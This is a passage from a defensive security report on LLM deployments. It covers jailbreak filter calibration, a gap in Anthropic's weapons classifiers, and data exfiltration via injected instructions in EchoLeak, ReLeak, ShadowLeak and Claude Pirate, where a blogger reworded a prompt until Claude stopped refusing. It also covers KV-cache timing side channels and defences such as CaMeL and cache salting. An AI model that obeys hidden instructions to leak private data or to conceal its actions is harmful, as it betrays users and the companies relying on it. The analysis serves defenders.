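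Thresholds also fail when the harmless text changes. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds so that filters would flag 5 per cent of 200 curated harmless prompts. When they applied the same thresholds to prompts from real users, a filter called MTK flagged between 11.6 and 27.2 per cent, depending on the model it was protecting. With Llama 2, MTK caught 96.5 per cent of attacks at the original threshold and 57 per cent after they reset the threshold using real prompts.

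Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A filter with a high AUROC can still miss every attack. If every attack scores higher than 92 per cent of harmless prompts and lower than the other 8 per cent, the AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that lets 95 per cent of harmless prompts through also lets every attack through. Tehabsim and colleagues found a case almost this bad. When MTK was used to protect Llama 3 against one family of jailbreaks, it had an AUROC of 0.918 but caught only 0.2 per cent of the attacks.

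Adding examples of that family to MTK's reference data raised detection of the family to 100 per cent, but average detection of the other 11 families fell from 78.5 to 72.7 per cent. Operators who update a filter after an attack therefore need to retest it on the attacks it used to catch.

The same problem affects comparisons between products. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) warns that differences between groups of filters may reflect their thresholds rather than their quality. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses a safer method. It sets each threshold so that 99 per cent of ordinary harmless prompts score below it, and keeps that threshold when the attacks change.

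### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers raise far fewer alarms, but they have the narrower task of stopping Claude from helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a constitution, a written description of what to allow and forbid. The original 2025 version refused 0.38 per cent of production traffic and increased the computation required by 23 per cent.

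The 2025 system checked prompts and answers separately. An answer that looks harmless by itself can look harmful next to the prompt that produced it, so the newer system described by Cunningham and colleagues checks them together. A probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score is high enough, the exchange goes to a larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score weights the probe at 55 per cent and the classifier at 45 per cent. A false alarm from the probe uses some extra computing time but doesn't block anyone unless the final score is also too high.

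Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05 per cent of all traffic. At that rate, the provider with 10 million requests a day would refuse 5,000 of them. If 950 of those were real attacks, about 19 per cent of the refusals would be justified.

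The drop from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent overstates how much the new design reduced refusals, because a system with the older design refused only 0.073 per cent in the same comparison. The saving in computing is much clearer, since the new system added only 3.5 per cent as much as the old one did.

The evidence on security is encouraging but limited. Hired testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the new system and found one serious vulnerability. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. At that rate, they would have found about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of finding one or none would be roughly 12 per cent if the attempts were independent. The two systems also protected different models. Still, no tester found a method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

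Escalating suspicious cases to a second stage helps only if that stage can recognise harmless ones. Lan and colleagues also sent uncertain cases to a stronger reviewer, but they set its threshold so low that it flagged 98.6 per cent of harmless examples in calibration. To miss no more than 1 per cent of attacks, their system had to escalate over 91 per cent of inputs, and it wrongly blocked at least 40 per cent of harmless inputs.

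Even a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent can be a serious problem for some users. If one request in a thousand concerned biology research and all the refusals were of those requests, half of the biology requests would fail. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company revised the constitution to set out harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier to block far fewer harmless biology questions.

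### Eleven months without the filter

These rates don't cover traffic that the filter never reads. For example, 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers, went without biological-weapons classifiers until April 2026. According to The Next Web's account of the company's August 2026 Risk Report, roughly 50,000 people had access and most could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even a relatively unskilled person who wanted to build a weapon.

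A marker meant only for internal use had turned off both the classifiers and their log. Anthropic later checked the transcripts with Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the 62 and found no clear misuse, though a few conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. The check would have missed any misuse that Sonnet 5 did not flag, but Anthropic had other reasons to think the danger was small, including that most of the conversations were short.

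Counting flags could have revealed the gap much sooner. The 133 million exchanges averaged about 400,000 a day, so at the 0.05 per cent rate measured on production traffic, the classifiers would have flagged about 200 daily. Even if contractors' conversations triggered the classifiers a hundredth as often, the chance of a week without a flag would be less than one in a million. Operators should therefore count flags separately for each route to the model and treat an unusually low count as a warning. They can also send a known forbidden prompt down every route each day to check that the filter blocks it.

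The failure was conventional by the test used here, because a rule requiring all traffic to pass through the classifiers would have prevented it. But the misuse it made possible would have consisted entirely of valid requests. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report, the blogger thezvi (2026) argues that someone who claims to have got past the classifiers may well have avoided them altogether instead of finding a jailbreak.

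### Whether a leaky filter is worth having

The usual argument for imperfect filters is that they make attacks harder. Cunningham and colleagues' tests support this. Testers took an average of 27 hours to find each jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the older design. They found only one such jailbreak against a version that read prompts and answers together, and it took 100 hours.

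Grouping a filter's alarms by account can also expose attackers whose jailbreaks fail, even if the filter is fairly noisy. If a filter catches 95 per cent of attacks, an attacker will need 20 attempts on average to get one through, and so will set off about 19 alarms. Nobody would notice those 19 individually among 100,000 false alarms. But at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, an honest account that sends 20 requests will usually set off none, so an account with 19 alarms stands out.

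It helps less with indirect injection, because the alarms appear on the victim's account and the attacker may need only one attempt. At the rate OpenAI measured for Astra, an invoice sent to 10,000 companies would mislead about 21 assistants. A filter that stops 82 per cent of such invoices would reduce that to about 4 if the filter and the model make mistakes independently. More will get through if the same wording tends to mislead both. The filter still prevents most of the harm and costs the companies little.

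Critics reply that a filter that fails even once gives false assurance. This objection is strong when one successful attack could be catastrophic, as with a biological weapon, and Anthropic's record supports it. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, the company rated the risk from its models as very low, a rating it has since corrected to low. The Next Web quotes the company's conclusion that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

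But this is a reason not to rely on the filter alone. Without it, every route would have been as exposed as the contractors' route. Anthropic also uses stronger classifiers to look for jailbreaks after the fact, pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and has contractors watch forums and black markets for more. These measures can catch some of what the blocking classifiers miss, if the traffic reaches them and somebody reads the results.

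For most companies, the harm from false assurance comes when they loosen other controls because they trust a filter. While the insurer's assistant can only summarise invoices, the garage's hidden line leads to a misleading summary that a claims handler may still question. If the insurer lets the assistant pay invoices because a filter now checks them, each hidden line the filter misses could cost the insurer $1,840.

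## Data leaving through answers and tool calls

An attacker can also use a hidden line to steal information. Suppose the line in the garage's invoice is an instruction to look up other policyholders' bank details, put them in a web address and open it. Because the assistant is allowed to read the claims database and the application is allowed to open web pages, the details could reach the attacker without anyone breaking into a system.

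Exfiltration through a model endpoint occurs when a model with legitimate access to private data sends it out in a form the system permits. This differs from a database breach, in which an intruder reads the records directly without involving the model. It also differs from a model reciting text it memorised in training, because that text comes from the weights and not from any database the model can query. Nor is it the same as an employee pasting a confidential contract into a public chatbot, because the employee chooses to send the contract and there may be no attacker.

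Leaks through answers and tool calls usually involve very little data. A bank account number takes fewer than 40 bytes, so a cap on outbound volume, which can hinder the theft of model weights, would not stop such a leak.

### Three conditions for a theft

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three conditions that together make this kind of data theft possible: the model can read private data, it takes in text that an attacker can influence, and it has some way to send data out. Removing any one condition prevents the theft in principle, but it is easy to believe wrongly that a condition has been removed.

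Operators can lose track of what private data a model can read, especially when its developer adds features. *Claude Pirate*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes an attack on Claude in October 2025 that stole the user's last conversation, which the model could reach through a new feature for searching past chats. Whether data is private also depends on who the attacker is. If an insurer's assistant can open only the file of the policyholder whose letter it is reading, a policyholder who puts an instruction in the letter can steal little that they couldn't have requested, apart from internal notes such as a suspicion of fraud.

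Untrusted text gets into places that look trustworthy. The insurer owns its claims database, but policyholders typed some of the text in it. SearchLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Varonis published in June 2026, put the attacker's prompt in a web link. One click on the link could expose the victim's emails, security codes and files, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

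Instructions to steal data can come from the developer, whom the model is supposed to obey, as well as from an outsider's text. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) warns that somebody could build a customised version of ChatGPT with a backdoor and collect its users' data.

The third condition is the hardest to check. Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026) describes how Check Point's researchers found a path out, through DNS lookups, from the environment in which ChatGPT runs code, which OpenAI had isolated from the internet. OpenAI told them it had already found the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a similar problem in Rovo, an AI agent for office work. An injected instruction could send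 out internal tickets and documents even when administrators had restricted web search for their whole organisation.

The three conditions don't have to hold at the same moment, either. An assistant with no internet access could save a policyholder's details in a shared file, and a second program with access could open the file an hour later. An operator therefore has to check the conditions for the assistant and everything its output can reach.

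### The ways out

Most of these thefts work because whatever follows the server's name in a web address goes to that server. An address can therefore contain a message, and whoever runs the server can read it in the log.

| Channel | How the data leaves | A control that closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Link in an answer | The user clicks on an address that contains the data | Showing links as plain text |
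| Image in an answer | The user's program loads the image without a click | Not loading images from outside |
| Web request | The agent opens an address that contains the data | A list of permitted destinations |
| Email | The agent sends or forwards a message | A fixed list of recipients |
| Code execution | Code written by the model uploads the data | Blocking the network from outside the sandbox |
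| Shared file | Another program or person opens a file the agent saved | Checking who can open it, and removing outside links |

Links are the oldest of these channels and require some action from the user, such as a click. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email made the assistant search the user's inbox and build a link containing what it found. The stolen text was written in invisible characters, so the link looked harmless. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon fixed a similar problem in its Q assistant by no longer displaying links, a crude measure that works without anyone having to recognise a malicious link.

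When an agent makes the request itself, its owner may have no record of it. In ShadowLeak, an email with hidden text made ChatGPT's research agent look for sensitive information in the user's Gmail account and visit a web address containing that information. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out, the user's employer could have monitored every laptop and connection it owned without seeing the request. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

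Data can leave without passing over the internet. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a flaw that Check Point published in September 2026. ChatGPT ran agents for different customers in isolated environments, but those environments could all reach the same internal service. An attacker could use that service to send instructions to another customer's agent and get data back. OpenAI has blocked this route.

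### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is the best documented of these attacks. Researchers at Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a worker's emails and files, and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. The attacker only had to send the victim an email. The victim didn't have to open it or click anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question later.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. When the victim asked about a project, for example, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with the confidential files. Instructions in the email made Copilot put the most sensitive details into the address of an image in its answer. The victim's program sent those details out when it tried to load the image. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so the victim would have seen at most a broken image.

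Microsoft had put several controls in the way, and the researchers had to get past each of them.

| Step | Control in place | Why it failed | What should have stopped the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot reads the email together with private files | A classifier for injected instructions | The email looked like an ordinary request to a colleague | Keeping outside email out of prompts that contain confidential files |
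| The answer includes an outside address | A filter that removed links | It missed one of the ways to write a link | Checking the answer in the form the user's program will display |
| The program loads the image | None, since loading was automatic | | Not loading images that an answer names |
| The request leaves the company | A list of servers the page could load content from | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch outside addresses | Keeping services that fetch arbitrary addresses off the list |

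For the first step, Reddy and Gujral recommend a hard separation between trusted and untrusted text. They suggest, among other things, putting tags around outside text and instructing the model not to follow commands inside them. Like other markers, these tags make injection harder but don't guarantee that it will fail. Leaving the email out of the prompt does separate it from trusted text, but makes Copilot less useful because people want answers that draw on their email.

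Only the first row involves anything specific to language models. The other three concern links, images and lists of servers, which web developers have dealt with for decades. By the test for conventional threats, EchoLeak entered through an AI-specific flaw and sent data out by a conventional route. Blocking outside images on the page would have stopped the leak no matter how easily the model could be tricked, and honest users would hardly have noticed. Willison found that vendors had fixed almost all such flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out.

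Microsoft deployed its fix in May 2025, about four months after the report, and reported no known attacks on customers.

### ReLeak, a year later

Closing one path for data leaks does not close the others. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes three more attacks on the same assistant. Simonovich works at Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security in the meantime.

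All three begin like EchoLeak, with an unread email and an ordinary question to Copilot. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes how each one continues.

In the first, Copilot again put confidential data into an image's address. When the browser loaded the image, Microsoft's search service Bing fetched it from the attacker's server, passing on the data as Teams had in EchoLeak. The same control applies, so a list of safe destinations can't include a service that fetches any address on request.

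In the second, Copilot put the data in a link inside a saved Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file. One of Microsoft's background programs later processed the file and followed the link. A filter on chat answers would not have caught that link. An egress rule for the background program would have stopped the request, provided the program doesn't need to contact unknown servers.

The third used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python in a sandbox that is supposed to have no network access. The researchers bypassed this restriction and sent data directly to an outside server. Network isolation has to be enforced where code inside the sandbox can't affect it, for example in a firewall around the machine.

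Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on 17 September, at most 50 days after Cato's first report. It fixed the Bing flaw on 15 November, at least 87 days after Cato reported it. Faisal quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato has a commercial interest because it sells protection against such attacks, but the comparison with the Teams flaw is hard to dispute.

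Cato knows of no victims, and there are no known victims of EchoLeak. ShadowLeak was also a demonstration by researchers. These attacks may be mostly confined to research, but the absence of known victims is weak evidence of that when the customer can't see the traffic and the email asks the assistant not to mention it. Microsoft and OpenAI are better able to check because they can search their own logs, if they know what to look for.

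Severity scores don't help much in deciding how seriously to take a flaw. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Microsoft gave SearchLeak 6.5 because the victim had to click on a link, while the database gave it 7.5 on the view that the victim didn't have to do anything.

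### A permitted server and a stranger's account

Teams and Bing shouldn't have been able to relay data to strangers. *Claude Pirate* describes a harder case, because the permitted server worked as designed.

In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude's code tool network access. By default, the tool could reach only a short list of destinations, mostly sites where programmers download software packages. The list also included Anthropic's own API, which lets customers upload files to their accounts.

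The attack began when the user asked Claude to summarise a document from the attacker. Instructions in the document made Claude save the user's last conversation as a file and run code to upload it to Anthropic. The code used the attacker's API key, so the file arrived in the attacker's account. One upload could hold 30 megabytes, or about 750 prompts the size of the insurer's. Claude complied on the first attempt but then refused for some time, apparently because a key in the middle of a document looked suspicious. The blogger eventually found a version that worked reliably.

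At a firewall, the theft would have looked the same as a legitimate upload, with an encrypted connection from Anthropic's sandbox to Anthropic's server. The allowlist controlled which servers the sandbox could reach, but the theft depended on whose account on an allowed server received the file. This gap exists at any service that many customers share, including cloud storage, code repositories and email. Larger services are more likely to be on an allowlist, and attackers can get accounts on them more easily.

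Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as a model safety issue outside the scope of its security flaw programme. Five days later it reversed that decision and blamed a mistake in its process. The first classification would have left the problem to the people who train the model. A rule about identity stops this attack without inconveniencing honest users, so by this report's test the missing control was conventional.

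Anthropic's documentation had already warned that attackers could trick Claude into sending data out, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did something unexpected. That is a lot to ask of users, who would have to read the code as it runs and notice that the key in it belongs to someone else.

The flaw remained after it was reported. In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for everyday office work, and two days later PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed the same kind of upload to an attacker's account. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, notes that the list of permitted domains was meant specifically to protect users from injected instructions that steal data.

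### Checking whose account receives the data

Embrace The Red recommends that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. An egress proxy between the sandbox and the internet can enforce this. It decrypts each request, removes any API key and inserts the user's own. A file that an attacker tries to steal then goes to the user's account, where the attacker can't read it. Because the proxy supplies the key, code in the sandbox never needs a working key that it could leak.

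Companies already do something similar for their staff with a proxy that adds a header to each sign-in request, listing the organisations whose accounts are allowed. Microsoft's and Google's services then block sign-ins to any other account, so an employee can use the company's cloud storage but not a private account with the same provider.

The check takes more work than an allowlist. The proxy has to decrypt traffic, which makes it a valuable target, and someone has to configure it to recognize how each service identifies accounts. If a service offers no reliable way to identify the account, the operator may have to block the service.

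An agent can leak data even when it sends the data to the correct server and account. Willison describes a flaw in GitHub's official connector, which gives an assistant access to a programmer's code. An attacker files a public bug report containing instructions. The assistant reads the report, looks in the programmer's private code and publishes what it finds as a proposed change to a public project, where anyone can read it. An operator therefore also has to restrict where inside an account an agent may write.

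### Approval, permissions and filters on answers

Requiring a person to approve each outgoing message can prevent leaks in cases like GitHub's, because the person can see that private code is about to become public. But approval works only if the person reads the request. Suppose the insurer's assistant sends 300 emails a day and an attack succeeds once in 100 days. At ten seconds per email, staff would spend 50 minutes a day checking. They would approve about 30,000 harmless emails for every bad one, so few would keep reading carefully.

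Some developers are moving away from constant approvals. Willison notes that Anthropic has made "auto mode", in which software approves or blocks most actions, the default for several plans of Claude Code, its coding tool. A sensible compromise is to require approval only for rare actions, such as the first message to a new recipient, and to show the approver the full address and text.

Approval also fails when the system doesn't classify an action as sending data. In EchoLeak, Copilot only wrote an answer. The victim's own program then made the request that sent the data out, without asking the victim to approve it.

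Narrow permissions need no further attention once set. When the handler wants a summary of one invoice, the assistant needs that invoice and perhaps one claim, but not the whole claims database, the web or outgoing email. The application can grant access for each task and withdraw it afterwards. Then, even if the assistant followed the hidden line in the garage's invoice, it would have access to nothing worth stealing and no way to send it.

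Data-loss filters search outgoing text for information that shouldn't leave, such as account numbers and keys. They were common in email systems long before language models. They are harder to apply to a model's answers, because the claims handler is entitled to see the policyholder's bank details and often asks for them. A filter that blocked every account number would block these legitimate answers too. The filter makes more sense on web addresses, tool calls and messages to outsiders, where an account number is much less likely to belong.

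Attackers can also get past such filters by encoding the data, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Checking the first prompt for signs of theft is unreliable too. In Reprompt, an earlier attack on the consumer version of Copilot, the attacker's server sent new instructions after the conversation had started, so nobody could tell from the opening prompt what the attacker would ask for, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

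A stricter rule lets the assistant open only complete addresses that existed before it read any private data. Such an address can't contain that data, so there is no need to search it for secrets. The choice of address can still leak a little information. If the attacker controls 32 permitted addresses, each choice can convey up to 5 bits, so seven choices are enough to leak a ten-digit account number. The operator should therefore limit the number of requests too.

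### Fixing the plan before reading the letter

All these measures are meant to limit the damage if the model follows the attacker's instructions. CaMeL, a design from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, instead keeps the attacker's text away from the decision about what to do (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025).

Suppose the claims handler asks the assistant to email the invoice total to the accounts department. CaMeL handles this with two models and an ordinary program.

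1. The first model sees the handler's request but not the invoice. It writes a plan as a short piece of code: fetch the invoice, extract the total, email the total to accounts.
2. The second model reads the invoice and returns the total. It can't use any tools.
3. The program carries out the plan. It labels every value with its origin and with who may read it, and values computed from labelled ones inherit the labels.
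4. Before each tool call, the program compares the labels with the operator's policy, then allows the call, refuses it or asks the handler.

If the invoice contains an instruction to send the claims database, the second model may well try to follow it, but it has no access to the database and the plan has no step for sending it. This protection does not depend on recognising the instruction as an attack. It resembles a parameterised query, where the command is complete before the user's input is added.

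The labels matter when a plan legitimately depends on untrusted text. If the handler asks the assistant to send the claim file to the address in the policyholder's letter, the plan is fixed, but the recipient depends on the letter. The labels record that the address came from the letter and that the file is private, so the policy can require the handler's approval. The same approach would solve the account problem in *Claude Pirate*, as long as the policy covered the key as well as the destination.

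With these guarantees, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's simulated tasks, while an undefended system completed 84 per cent. The first version of the paper reported 67 per cent for CaMeL. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended system. If that ratio held for the insurer, a question would cost about 10 cents instead of 3.45.

That tradeoff seems reasonable for an assistant with access to bank details, but the guarantee is limited. The second model can still return a false total, just as the hidden line in the policyholder's letter could produce a false date. The operator has to write policies that are strict enough to be effective but loose enough that staff aren't approving actions all day. Some information can also leak through the system's actions. For instance, if a plan opens an outside page once for every claim a customer has made, the page's owner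 can count the claims.

Fixed plans are harder to make when each step depends on the last. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) adapted the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The model writes a plan in advance, with branches for what it might encounter. The system kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models on a standard test. The paper also found that an attacker who controls what appears on the screen can steer the agent into the wrong branch, making it do something the plan allows but the user didn't want.

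*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) collects six simpler designs, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger consequential actions. One design lets the model choose only from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. This is very safe, but it suits a customer service menu better than a claims assistant.

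Willison points out that none of this helps people who connect tools to an assistant themselves. A user who adds an email connector from one company and a web browser from another may create all three conditions, even though no developer chose to.

### Whether useful agents need all three

The obvious objection is that an agent missing any one of the three conditions isn't worth having. Bowley argues in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people underestimate how much the conditions restrict what agents can do. To answer a policyholder, for example, the claims assistant has to read the letter, look up the policy and send a reply.

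The objection is weaker than it looks for this task, because the assistant needs all three abilities only in a limited form. The application can give it only one policyholder's file and take the reply address from the insurer's records instead of the letter. A hidden instruction could then make the assistant send policyholders their own data, which is a small loss. Most routine office work probably also involves a known recipient and a limited set of records.

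Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule of thumb. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise it. The third property is broader than Willison's, since it covers an agent that deletes files as well as one that leaks them.

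The objection is much stronger for open-ended assistants. Someone who asks an agent to plan a trip using their email, calendar and whatever it finds on the web can't list the recipients in advance, and may not want to approve every page. The newest models rarely follow injected instructions, so many people will reasonably accept the risk for a holiday booking. An insurer that holds a million policyholders' bank details has much more to lose from the same mistake, and it can avoid most of the risk by never giving such an agent access to the database.

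## Leaks between customers through shared caches and traffic patterns

An assistant that can't open web pages or send email may still leak information through side channels. A side channel reveals information through how a system behaves, such as how quickly it answers, rather than through what it outputs. The assistant's prompts share machines with other customers' prompts, and its answers cross networks that strangers can watch. An attacker can send ordinary requests from a valid account and time the answers, or record encrypted traffic on a network they can already observe. Unlike an intruder in a breach, this attacker reads no data directly and needn't break any rule that the system enforces.

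### What a quick answer gives away

Reusing the KV cache makes the first token arrive sooner. When customers share a cache, a customer who sees an unusually fast first token can infer that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured how much caching speeds up the first token on vLLM with a 7-billion-weight model. For prompts with a shared beginning of 2,119 tokens, the first token took 149.6 milliseconds if the engine had to process that beginning and 32.8 milliseconds if that beginning was in the cache. The gap was wider with a different engine on an Apple chip, 1,861 milliseconds against 173, so the effect doesn't depend on one program's design.

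A quick answer only confirms a guess, but an attacker may not need many guesses. Suppose the insurer's prompts begin with a standard form that the attacker knows, except for the surname, postcode and type of claim, which each have 1,000 possible values. Guessing all three together could take a billion requests. But because the cache matches text from the beginning, the attacker can try surnames until one gives a quick answer, then postcodes, then types of claim. That takes at most 3,000 requests, or 50 minutes at one request a second, compared with nearly 32 years for a billion requests.

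Many engines match text in fixed blocks, which complicates the attack. vLLM's default block is 16 tokens, and the engine reuses a block only if all 16 match. If the three fields fall in the same block, the attacker has to guess them together, from a billion combinations. Addagada estimates that 16 tokens of free text have about 10⁸³ possibilities, far too many to guess. Forms leave much less to guess, because the attacker may know every token in the block except, for example, an eight-digit account number, which has only 100 million possible values. An attacker who only wants to know whether a particular person has made a claim needs a single request, whatever the block size.

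The position of the private field also affects how easily an attacker can detect a right guess. Addagada's gap of 117 milliseconds comes from reusing all 2,119 tokens, or about 0.055 milliseconds per token. If the surname is at the end of the form, a right guess matches only one more block than a wrong one and saves less than a millisecond, which normal network delays can easily hide. If the surname comes first and 2,000 tokens of standard text follow it, a right guess matches all of that text and the gap is large. The attacker cannot simply repeat a measurement to average out the noise, because the first try puts the guess in the cache and makes later tries quick even if the guess is wrong.

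*I Know What You Asked*, published at the NDSS security conference in 2025, describes an attack that avoids the need to measure such small differences. Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026) explain in *BlockJack* that an engine may give priority to the request that matches the most cached text. The attacker submits several guesses together, and the order in which the answers come back shows which guess was right. Addagada describes the same attack as a comparison of response times and reports that it succeeded 99 to 100 per cent of the time against SGLang's cache.

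In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) tested three published attacks on SGLang in conditions that favour the attacker, with the engine processing one request at a time. An attack based on response times identified the first token of a secret from 467 candidates 92.4 per cent of the time on a model with 14 billion weights, but 6.2 per cent of the time on one with 1.8 billion. An attack based on the order of answers worked about as well on small models as on large ones, and found between 67.6 and 81.8 per cent of its targets within 10,000 guesses.

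### When the difference is large enough to measure

Pennas and colleagues found that response times leak more when prompts share a longer beginning and the model is larger, because the engine then saves more work by reusing the cache. Faster processors narrow the timing difference between cached and uncached prompts. Heavy load hides it, since the time a request spends waiting in queues and batches outweighs the time the cache saves. At high request rates, they could barely distinguish cached from uncached prompts on any of the models they tested. An operator can't rely on heavy load for protection, because an attacker can wait until traffic drops.

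The same paper reports that up to 52.5 per cent of secrets in prompts are recoverable. The figure comes from a test in which Pennas and colleagues masked the names and other personal details in four collections of prompts and had a language model guess the missing words from the context. The model recovered between 22.8 and 52.5 per cent, depending on the collection. This suggests that many private details are easy to guess, which would shorten an attacker's list of candidates. The test didn't involve an attack on a live service, so it doesn't measure whether the attacker could confirm a guess by timing one.

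### Who shares a cache with whom

*Auditing Prompt Caching*, an audit of commercial services, recommended giving each user a separate cache or not reusing cached text between requests at all. Most large providers have chosen something in between. Pennas and colleagues list the boundaries within which each service reuses cached text.

| Service | Who can share cached text | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|
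| OpenAI | One organisation | 5 to 60 minutes |
| Anthropic | One workspace | The session |
| Azure OpenAI | One subscription | Not disclosed |
| Amazon Bedrock | One account | 5 minutes |
| Google Vertex AI | One project | 1 minute to 30 days |
| vLLM, default settings | Everyone on the server | No fixed limit |

At any of the first five, a stranger with their own account can't probe the insurer's prompts. But the boundaries don't separate people inside them from each other. For example, a marketing employee at the insurer might have a key for the same organisation as the claims assistant. The employee could send prompts that begin with the claims form and find out whether a particular colleague has made a claim, even without access to the claims database. Anthropic recently narrowed its boundary from the organisation to the workspace, so an insurer using its service could prevent this by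 giving each application its own workspace.

The public is less of a threat than it may seem, because the attack requires control over the beginning of the prompt. An employee with an API key has that control, but a visitor to a chatbot usually doesn't. Pennas and colleagues give the example of a support chatbot that puts each customer's name and account number before the customer's question, and an attacker who guesses names. A visitor who can only type after those details can't change them to test a guess.

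Servers that companies or small providers run themselves are probably the most exposed. vLLM added an option to separate caches after a published vulnerability notice about this leak, but operators have to switch it on.

### What it costs to close the channel

Separate caches are the simplest defence. vLLM's option adds a salt, a value that differs between customers, to the key under which the engine stores each cached block. Two customers who send the same text then get different keys, so neither can find the other's blocks. Because this rule about identity stops the attack without blocking honest customers, the side channel is a conventional threat, even though the attacker sends only valid requests.

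The amount of extra computation from separating caches depends on who shares each one. If the provider gives the insurer its own cache, almost no extra computation is needed, because the 8,000 tokens that open the insurer's prompts are its own text. Giving each claims handler a cache would add much more. Suppose 100 handlers ask 2,000 questions over an eight-hour day, and cached text expires after five minutes without use. With a shared cache, a question arrives every 14 seconds and keeps the text available. With separate caches, each handler asks a question every 24 minutes, so the text has always expired and the engine processes all 10,000 tokens every time instead of 2,000.

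Researchers have proposed several ways to keep more of the benefit.

| Defence | Cost | What still leaks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each customer | First token 44 to 46% later on a 14-billion-weight model | Nothing between customers | Yan and Zhang |
| Delaying all sensitive answers | First token after 417 ms instead of 149 ms | Almost nothing | Yan and Zhang |
| Delaying answers when someone seems to be guessing (Mirage) | 418 ms during an attack, 150 ms otherwise | The first guess | Yan and Zhang |
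| Isolating prompts that a classifier marks as sensitive (SafeKV) | A second model, and no sharing until it has finished | Secrets the classifier misses | Pennas and colleagues |
| Isolating text after a shared beginning (CacheSolidarity) | First token within 6% of full sharing | Some correct first guesses | Pennas and colleagues |
| Adding the salt where private text begins (KVGov) | An estimated 7% of the cache's benefit | Guesses at the shared opening | Addagada |

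These costs come from different models and workloads, so they don't rank the defences.

CacheSolidarity records which customer first sent each block of text. When a second customer reuses a block, the system flags it, and after that other customers can't reuse the owner's text beyond that point. Customers can still share the cached text of a common form, but someone who guesses the surname another customer entered doesn't get a faster response that would confirm the guess. Compared with separate caches for each user, CacheSolidarity reused up to 70 per cent more cached text and cut latency by up to 30 per cent. The gain depends on how much text users have in common. In a test where users repeated only their own prompts, it performed about the same as separate caches.

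The system left about 4 per cent of prompts containing secrets unprotected, mainly because it flags a block only after somebody has shared it. An attacker who is the first to share a form and guesses right on the first try still gets a quick answer. SafeKV left about 3 per cent unprotected because its classifier missed indirect statements such as "I pick up insulin weekly".

Mirage has a similar gap, because by default it does not delay a customer's first guess. It counts how many different continuations a customer tries after the same sensitive beginning. Once there are too many, the gateway holds back that customer's answers so that they take as long as uncached ones. The processors do other work during the delay, so no computing time is wasted. With this defence, none of the three attacks succeeded more than 0.4 per cent of the time. A single undelayed guess is little use against 1,000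 surnames, but it is enough to check whether a particular person made a claim. An operator can set Mirage to delay the first guess too, but this also slows down all first requests from honest customers.

The insurer's application sends the same 8,000 tokens followed by a different letter every 14 seconds, although Yan and Zhang argue that no honest user tries so many continuations of one beginning. Each new letter adds one point to the account's score, which decays by 0.5% per second. The score would settle at about 14, above the default threshold of 1. If the provider treated these prompts as sensitive and did not list the application as trusted, Mirage would delay the insurer's answers all day.

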